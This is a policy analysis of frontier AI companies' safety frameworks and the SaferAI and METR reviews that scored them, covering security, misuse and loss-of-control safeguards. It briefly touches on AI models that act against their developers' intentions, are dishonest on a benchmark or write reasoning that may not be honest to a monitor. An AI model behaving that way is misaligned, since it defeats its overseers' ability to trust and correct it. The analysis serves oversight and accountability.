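Anthropic explained its rewrite at length. xAI and Google DeepMind explained their 2025 changes much less, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The table combines the study's comparison of xAI's February and August texts with the limits that xAI introduced in August.

| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 edition | Gained or lost |
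|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Outside experts would attack the safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted experts or government agencies unredacted documents | Lost a named measure and binding force |
| Law enforcement | xAI would notify it "immediately" | xAI "may notify" it | Lost binding force and a time limit |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Limit left for later | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Gained a figure |
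| Dishonesty on the MASK benchmark | Limit left for later | Less than 1 in 2 | Gained a figure |

The change on outside testing is the most serious, because an expert who attacks xAI's safeguards may find that xAI is wrong about them. Reading an unredacted document only shows an expert what xAI believes about its safeguards, and even access to the documents is optional.

Stelling and colleagues describe a general shift from "would" to "may", which is accurate for the clauses they quote but not for the whole framework. xAI's draft had already presented refusal training and filters only as options, so they were not binding even before the revision. They also write that the draft contained specific capability thresholds that xAI later removed. This seems inconsistent with the draft, in which xAI postponed its thresholds to a later edition, though readers could have taken the draft's benchmarks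 as provisional thresholds.

Their comparison table records only losses of precision. The limit of 1 in 20, though flawed, was a gain for outsiders who want to check a safeguard, but it lasted less than a year. Someone who compared only the February 2025 and June 2026 texts would not know that xAI had ever set either figure.

### Google DeepMind's looser updates and firmer assessments

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, committed the company to updating a model's safety case after launch through red-teaming and revised threat models. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced both with "post-market monitoring", a term from product regulation for tracking how a product performs in use. The safety case and safeguards now "may be updated if deemed necessary", wording that Stelling and colleagues single out as discretionary.

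The revision made the clause less binding and removed two named measures. The new term might cover more than the old ones, because the company could learn from real misuse as well as from tests. But a company that did no red-teaming after launch would have fallen short of version 2.0 and probably would not fall short of version 3.0.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The safeguards remained examples, so the wording became more precise about when the company had to make a safety case but not about what the case had to prove.

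Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, mostly made the wording more precise. It raised the recommended security for the misuse thresholds from level 2 to level 2+, but did not make that level binding. It also replaced the illustrative misalignment levels with required assessments, without specifying a figure.

### OpenAI's beta and version 2

In the first edition of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

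In version 2, OpenAI replaced this rule with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The beta's levels were debatable, but they defined a result that testers could check. OpenAI could not release a model if testers could still get high-level help from it with its filters on. "Sufficiently" does not define a comparable result.

Version 2 is more specific in other respects. It names sixteen security practices and requires OpenAI to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and the beta had little comparable to either. The revision improved the procedure but removed the clearest statement of what the safeguards had to achieve.

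OpenAI also narrowed its search for new dangers. Stelling and colleagues note that the beta included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, and that OpenAI at the time called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive". No company they assessed now commits to such a process. Without one, a company may have no safeguard clause for a danger it didn't expect, however precise its other clauses are.

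OpenAI is not known to have published a version 3 of its framework, so its most precise new wording is still in blog posts. Microsoft published a new version of its framework in February 2026, but it is unclear whether Meta and Amazon revised theirs this year.

### From weaker wording to weaker practice

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may promise less without doing less. It may strengthen its internal work while simplifying its public text, or correct a badly set commitment. A company may also make strong promises and ignore them.

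Anthropic's practice on insiders was stricter than its revised wording. Version 2.2 of its framework removed employees with access to the model weights from the list of attackers to defend against. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 and announced a two-person rule for access to the weights. This rule mainly restrains the employees that version 2.2 had excluded, although two of them could still work together to get around it.

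Some developers have also combined firm wording with poor practice. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. Anthropic's first policy was quite prescriptive about testing, yet Anthropic later found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that these omissions had posed little risk.

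Companies may also have a legal reason to promise less. Under California's law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. A cautious lawyer might recommend deleting a sentence about a safeguard the company intends to keep, for fear of a lawsuit over a brief lapse. Outsiders would still lose the ability to hold the company to that commitment.

Weaker wording is therefore poor evidence about safeguards that already exist, but probably better evidence about those a company has yet to build. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers because it needed them to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. If a firm requirement led to that work, softer requirements may lead companies to do less of it.

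Anthropic hopes that public goals will have a similar effect. Version 3.0 requires it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of such goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". By 2 April 2026, about five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had met its goal of launching research projects on stronger security and replaced it with more detailed goals. Launching these projects is a decent start, but it is much easier than stopping a state from stealing a model.

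Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required security against state attackers for any model that dramatically accelerated AI research, unless Anthropic used its exception for reckless competitors. The current policy allows Anthropic to go ahead without that security if it publishes a Risk Report that discusses the gap.

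## What outside reviewers concluded

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published frameworks low marks, with a top score of 34% and a median of 18%. METR found that most of the same twelve companies covered most of the main topics. The findings are compatible because METR recorded whether each framework had a clause on a topic, while SaferAI judged how much the clause contained.

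### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them and setting limits, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who can challenge them). Most of the criteria about safeguards are in the group on treating risks.

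For each criterion, the researchers gave a framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher marked the first three groups of criteria, another marked governance, and two more checked everything. SaferAI published its reasons for each mark, more than 100,000 words in all, so a company can dispute a specific judgment.

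SaferAI calls its standard aspirational because other industries took decades to develop the practices it looks for. The absolute scores therefore matter less than the differences in scores between companies and between subjects.

The table gives the overall scores and the marks for three kinds of safeguard. It includes three companies that have rarely come up in the comparison so far: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the small developer Magic, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

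| Company | Overall | Security | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 34% | 30% | 2% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 40% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% | 25% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 74% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 30% | 19% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 6% | 15% | 5% |
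| NAVER | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 19% | 15% | 0% |

Amazon's 74% for security is the highest mark in the table. SaferAI gives 60% of the weight to how precisely a company defines its security measures, and 40% to whether it shows in advance that they are sufficient. Amazon got 90% for precision and 50% for proof:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 54% + 20% = 74%

A company can also earn its security score through strong outside verification, if that would make the score higher. Amazon scored 0% for outside verification, so this option doesn't change the calculation.

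The same calculation doesn't quite reproduce the published scores for loss of control. The weights in SaferAI's appendix give Anthropic 16% instead of 14%, and OpenAI 32% instead of 30%. The difference changes either company's overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

The overall scores could more easily mislead a reader. The three columns on safeguards make up only an eighth of the total, so Amazon's 74% for security adds about 3 points to its overall 18%. On those three columns alone, using SaferAI's weights, Amazon comes first with 38%, just ahead of OpenAI with 37% and Anthropic with 32%. Anthropic leads overall largely because of its 49% for governance, where SaferAI credits it with a dedicated executive for the policy and protection for staff who report violations. These measures are useful, but they don't make commitments about encryption or classifiers more precise.

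### Security measures and security results

SaferAI marks safeguards separately from the result they must achieve, which it calls a "key control indicator". This is close to the distinction between a named measure and an outcome standard, and the two sets of marks are very different. The results column below averages two marks, one for describing the result in words and one for putting a figure on it.

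| Company | Security measures | Required security result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 5% |
| G42 | 34% | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 63% |
| Meta | 10% | 38% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% |

Amazon describes its equipment best but is much weaker on what that equipment must withstand. Google DeepMind scores well for tying its thresholds to RAND's security levels and giving reasons, but poorly on the measures it would use. OpenAI scores only 10% for describing the required result in words and 0% for giving a figure, because it doesn't define how much security would be enough. These assessments are consistent with the wording of the companies' frameworks.

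SaferAI weights the measures about two and a half times as heavily as the results, which favours companies like Amazon. If the two counted equally, Amazon would still lead these eight companies, but Google DeepMind would rise from fifth place to second. Equal weights seem at least as reasonable, since a hired team can test a well-defined result even if the company never names its tools.

Some individual marks are debatable. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for describing a security result, citing Meta's rule that only "a small number of experts" may have access at the critical threshold. But a limit on access is a measure rather than a result, and Meta got only 10% for the precision of its measures. G42 got 90% for describing its results, the highest mark for any company, but it describes nearly the same attacker in its top two security levels.

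#### Proof that the measures are enough

Amazon's 50% for proof is also the highest mark any company got on that criterion. SaferAI awarded it mainly because Amazon uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as its specification requires. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a test, which can only cover the cases somebody thought to try. But it covers only the software and the specification, so it wouldn't rule out, for example, two engineers stealing the weights together.

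SaferAI gave OpenAI and Anthropic the highest score of any company, 25%, for having outsiders verify their security. It credits OpenAI for requiring independent audits of High models, but notes that OpenAI gives no such detail for Critical ones.

### Why no misuse score exceeds 40%

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored 40% on misuse safeguards. Each received 50% for precision and 25% for proof, and no other company scored higher on either.

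SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same 50% for precision, but their frameworks differed. In the edition SaferAI read, Anthropic described detailed measures for its basic level of protection but mostly the results to be achieved for ASL-3. OpenAI listed fairly detailed safeguards without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed safeguards that it "may include". The score covers both how specific the safeguards are and how firmly the company commits to them, so readers can't tell from the 50% alone whether a company made a vague promise or gave a precise list of options.

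Some of SaferAI's marks also don't clearly reflect its rule about discretionary wording. OpenAI and xAI both got 50% on whether they would stop work if their safeguards fell short. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level, while xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, a commitment SaferAI describes as heavily hedged. xAI presumably gained marks for its numerical conditions for deployment, but the two companies have very different obligations despite their equal marks.

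SaferAI wants a company to set a target for its safeguards and show by experiment that they will meet it. Its example is a developer that works out how much refusal training its model needs to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. That would be much better than anything in the twelve frameworks. A good target would also need to specify how long the attacker keeps trying and how soon the company would notice.

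#### The missing number

SaferAI concludes that no company sets a measurable limit for its misuse safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99%. But xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit of this type, though a less strict one. It allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so the model had to decline or otherwise fail to answer more than 95% of them.

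SaferAI quotes xAI's figure but classifies it as a sign of how dangerous the model is. Under this classification, a high answer rate indicates danger, and xAI responds by not deploying the model. SaferAI gave xAI 10% for its numerical sign of danger and 0% for a numerical limit on its safeguards. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI 10% each for such a limit, though neither has a figure comparable to xAI's.

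SaferAI's classification has some merit. If a model knows a good deal of biology, the rate at which it answers restricted questions depends heavily on refusal training and filters. A low rate would tell an outsider nothing about the safeguards only if the model didn't know the answers. Stelling and colleagues partly accept that the rate reflects safeguards, observing elsewhere that xAI's figures seem to measure risk both before and after safeguards. They also count xAI's limit on dishonesty towards the result it requires of its safeguards against loss of control, and it is hard to see why the limit on restricted answers should be treated differently.

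The claim was therefore too strong as a description of the August 2025 text. But even if SaferAI had corrected it and given xAI 50% on that criterion, xAI's overall score would have risen by less than half a point. SaferAI's broader complaint still holds, because xAI set its limit on an unpublished list of questions and has since dropped it.

### Loss of control and acceptable risk

Companies scored worst on safeguards against models that act against their developers' intentions. The median score was 6%, and nine of the twelve companies got 10% or less. SaferAI wants a company to identify the level of ability at which these safeguards become necessary, set technical milestones, and explain why the safeguards will be ready in time. No company got more than 25% for such a plan.

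OpenAI has the highest score, 30%, mostly because it lists properties that a model or its safeguards should have. SaferAI gave it 50% for evidence because of this list, while conceding that the list contains goals for the model's behaviour and no measurable thresholds. The 50% seems generous, because a list of desirable properties doesn't explain how a company will collect evidence, which is what the checklist for this criterion covers. A company could, for example, deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether its safeguards catch it.

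Google DeepMind scored 22% in large part because it acknowledges that safeguards rest on assumptions, such as assumptions about how a model tends to behave. SaferAI wants companies to state these assumptions and test them. For instance, a company that reads its model's written reasoning should say that it assumes the reasoning is honest. Outsiders could then watch for evidence that the assumption doesn't hold.

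The study also helps explain why words like "sufficiently" are hard to check. A safeguard is sufficient if it reduces the risk to a level the company accepts, but no company has fully defined that level. SaferAI's example of a complete definition is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Under that definition, a company whose safeguard cut the yearly chance of such damage from 5% to 2% would know it needed to do more.

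xAI comes part of the way in its August 2025 text by describing the harm as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it refers to a "non-trivial risk" of this happening, and one reader might take that to mean one in ten while another takes it to mean one in a million. OpenAI's main framework similarly puts a size on severe harm without giving an acceptable probability. Companies may not know how to estimate such probabilities yet. They could still publish a rough range and explain how they arrived at it, which would give critics something to correct.

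### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. It calls this score the "peer ceiling".

In a simplified example, two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80% and 20%, averaging 50%. The other scores 10% and 60%, averaging 35%. The ceiling is the average of the best score on each criterion, 80% and 60%, which is 70%, although neither company is close to that.

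The gap between 54% and the median of 18% is good evidence against the excuse that clauses are vague because nobody knows how to write firmer ones, since competitors have already published some. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark belongs to a smaller company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

The ceiling is much less encouraging for safeguards other than security:

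| Subject | Best score of any company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 74% | 74% |
| Misuse measures | 40% | 40% |
| Loss-of-control measures | 30% | 38% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already match the best existing framework on misuse, so they could improve only by writing something new, not by copying competitors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow from decades of work on computer security, whereas there is no equivalent for AI misuse. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it, since OpenAI already requires itself to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and could publish some of those figures without any new science.

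The ceiling also doesn't show that one company could adopt all the best provisions together. For the required security result, it combines G42's description of attackers with Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels. These are different scales, so a company would have to choose one or work out how they correspond. Amazon's description of its security also depends partly on Amazon owning the data centres and the key management service. A developer that rents its computers could demand similar protections from its supplier, but couldn't copy Amazon's text unchanged.

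The method also tends to overstate the ceiling. Some marks are bound to be too high and others too low, and the highest of twelve will often be one that is too high. The true ceiling may be a little below 54%, though it is probably still far above the median.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The marks apply to the frameworks roughly as they stood in late 2025. At least five of the twelve companies have since published new versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and NAVER.

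SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Part of Anthropic's 40% score for security came from its detailed description of ASL-2, which the company removed in version 3.0. SaferAI also credited Anthropic for deciding in advance what evidence would show that its safeguards were working, a requirement the company has also removed. A new assessment would probably give Anthropic lower marks for safeguards, although its regular Risk Reports might make up some of the difference.

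When NAVER rewrote its framework, it dropped the evaluation timetable for which SaferAI had given it 90%, one of the highest marks in the study. Google DeepMind might now score higher on loss of control, because version 3.1 of its framework requires assessments of that risk.

#### Judgment

The seven marks leave wide gaps in the middle of the scale. A reviewer who finds a clause a little better than "partially addressed" has to choose between 25% and 50%. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only about one point, so a few such choices could reverse their order. For example, SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for the oversight that its Long-Term Benefit Trust provides. Changing that one mark to 25% would lower Anthropic's overall score by about 1.25 points.

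xAI's 0% for security measures is another close call. By SaferAI's own definitions, 0% is for a subject that a company doesn't mention, and 10% is for one that it barely acknowledges. xAI did mention security standards, without describing any of them, so 10% would have been defensible. Its overall score would have risen by about a quarter of a point.

SaferAI's reviewers discussed their marks until few disagreements remained. This makes the marks more consistent but hides which ones were controversial. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed an alternative in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They suggest applying it through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the rest of the group's. If SaferAI had surveyed 20 experts and published the spread of their marks, readers could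 have seen whether Anthropic's narrow lead was large compared with the disagreement among experts.

#### SaferAI's work with G42

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a role that Stelling and colleagues disclose several times, and G42 came third. The 90% mark for G42's security levels looks generous, but G42 would still have come third with 50%, because its total would drop by about a third of a point and it is 3 points ahead of Meta.

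G42's high score comes much more from its 38% for governance, where the company promises annual external audits and has a management committee for risk. The conflict of interest could matter there even if the reviewers were fair, because a company that takes advice from SaferAI is more likely to include the provisions SaferAI looks for. The score may then partly measure how well G42's framework fits the criteria. That isn't necessarily bad, because external audits are a good idea whoever suggests them.

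#### Commitments that are present but weak

SaferAI also warns that its criteria give a company credit for having a process, without measuring how good the process is. For example, xAI received some credit for its very lenient limit on dishonesty. A company could also score well for defining a capability threshold so high that dangerous models never reach it.

SaferAI read only the frameworks and did not assess company practice. It left out model cards and research papers because these may describe something a company did once and never promised to repeat. That is sensible for a study of commitments, but it means that the published test results for Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, don't count unless the policy refers to them.

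### One clause, present and imprecise

METR's simpler survey records which of nine common elements each framework contains and quotes the relevant passages. METR counted xAI among the eleven companies with a clause on the security of model weights, while SaferAI gave xAI 0% for its security measures.

METR and SaferAI are both right. xAI's sentence about a "motivated non-state actor" is about security, so it belongs in METR's count, but it doesn't identify any protection. SaferAI gave xAI 25% for describing the required result, since the sentence does mention an attacker. It criticised xAI for leaving "motivated" undefined, and for describing what it had already done without committing to do anything when a model becomes more dangerous.

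Other elements show similar differences:

| Company and subject | METR's survey | SaferAI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, security measures | Present | 74% |
| xAI, security measures | Present | 0% |
| NAVER, security measures | Absent | 0% |
| OpenAI, timing and frequency of evaluations | Present | 0% |
| NAVER, timing and frequency of evaluations | Present | 90% |
| Google DeepMind, halting development | Present | 10% |

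METR's count alone doesn't distinguish Amazon from xAI, and SaferAI's marks for measures alone don't distinguish xAI, which made a weak statement about theft, from NAVER, which made none. If someone stole xAI's weights, a critic could at least ask whether the thief was a motivated non-state actor, whereas NAVER's framework contains no claim about theft to check.

METR and SaferAI disagree about evaluations partly because they use different definitions. METR counts promises to test a model before deployment. SaferAI wants tests at a fixed interval, such as every six months, and a further trigger based on the computing power used in training. OpenAI could therefore specify when it tests its models and still get no credit from SaferAI for how often it repeats the tests.

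Two people using METR's approach would usually get the same answer. It is also a good way to find subjects that a framework omits, and the quotations let readers judge the wording for themselves. But a company could appear in all nine rows by writing nine vague sentences. For example, all twelve companies have a clause on accountability, but their median SaferAI score for governance is 20%.

### Why reviewers rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently

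SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta in the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*.

AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute assess a company's wider record, including its safety research and what it publishes about its models, while SaferAI assesses only what the framework commits the company to do. Google DeepMind can therefore do well for its research and still lose marks for writing that it will update its safety cases "if deemed necessary".

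SaferAI's own marks for safeguards put Google DeepMind first, however:

| Subject | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 10% | 25% |
| Misuse measures | 25% | 40% |
| Loss-of-control measures | 8% | 22% |
| Modelling how harm could happen | 41% | 13% |
| Watching for new risks after release | 63% | 10% |
| Stopping work if safeguards fall short | 50% | 10% |

Meta's framework compensates in other areas. Meta publishes concrete scenarios of how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, holds workshops to look for new ones, and promises to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk. A reader might reasonably prefer Meta's framework for judging whether a company has thought about the dangers, but would learn more from Google DeepMind's about which protections the company will install, even though many of them are optional.

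All of these rankings also assess the safeguards much less directly than a test would. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had the highest overall score in SaferAI's study, but reading its policy would not have revealed those flaws. Its competitors' systems might have done no better under the same attack. Such tests depend on companies giving testers access and letting them report what they find, but none of the twelve frameworks promises that outside evaluators can publish their findings without interference. SaferAI gave every company 0% on that criterion.
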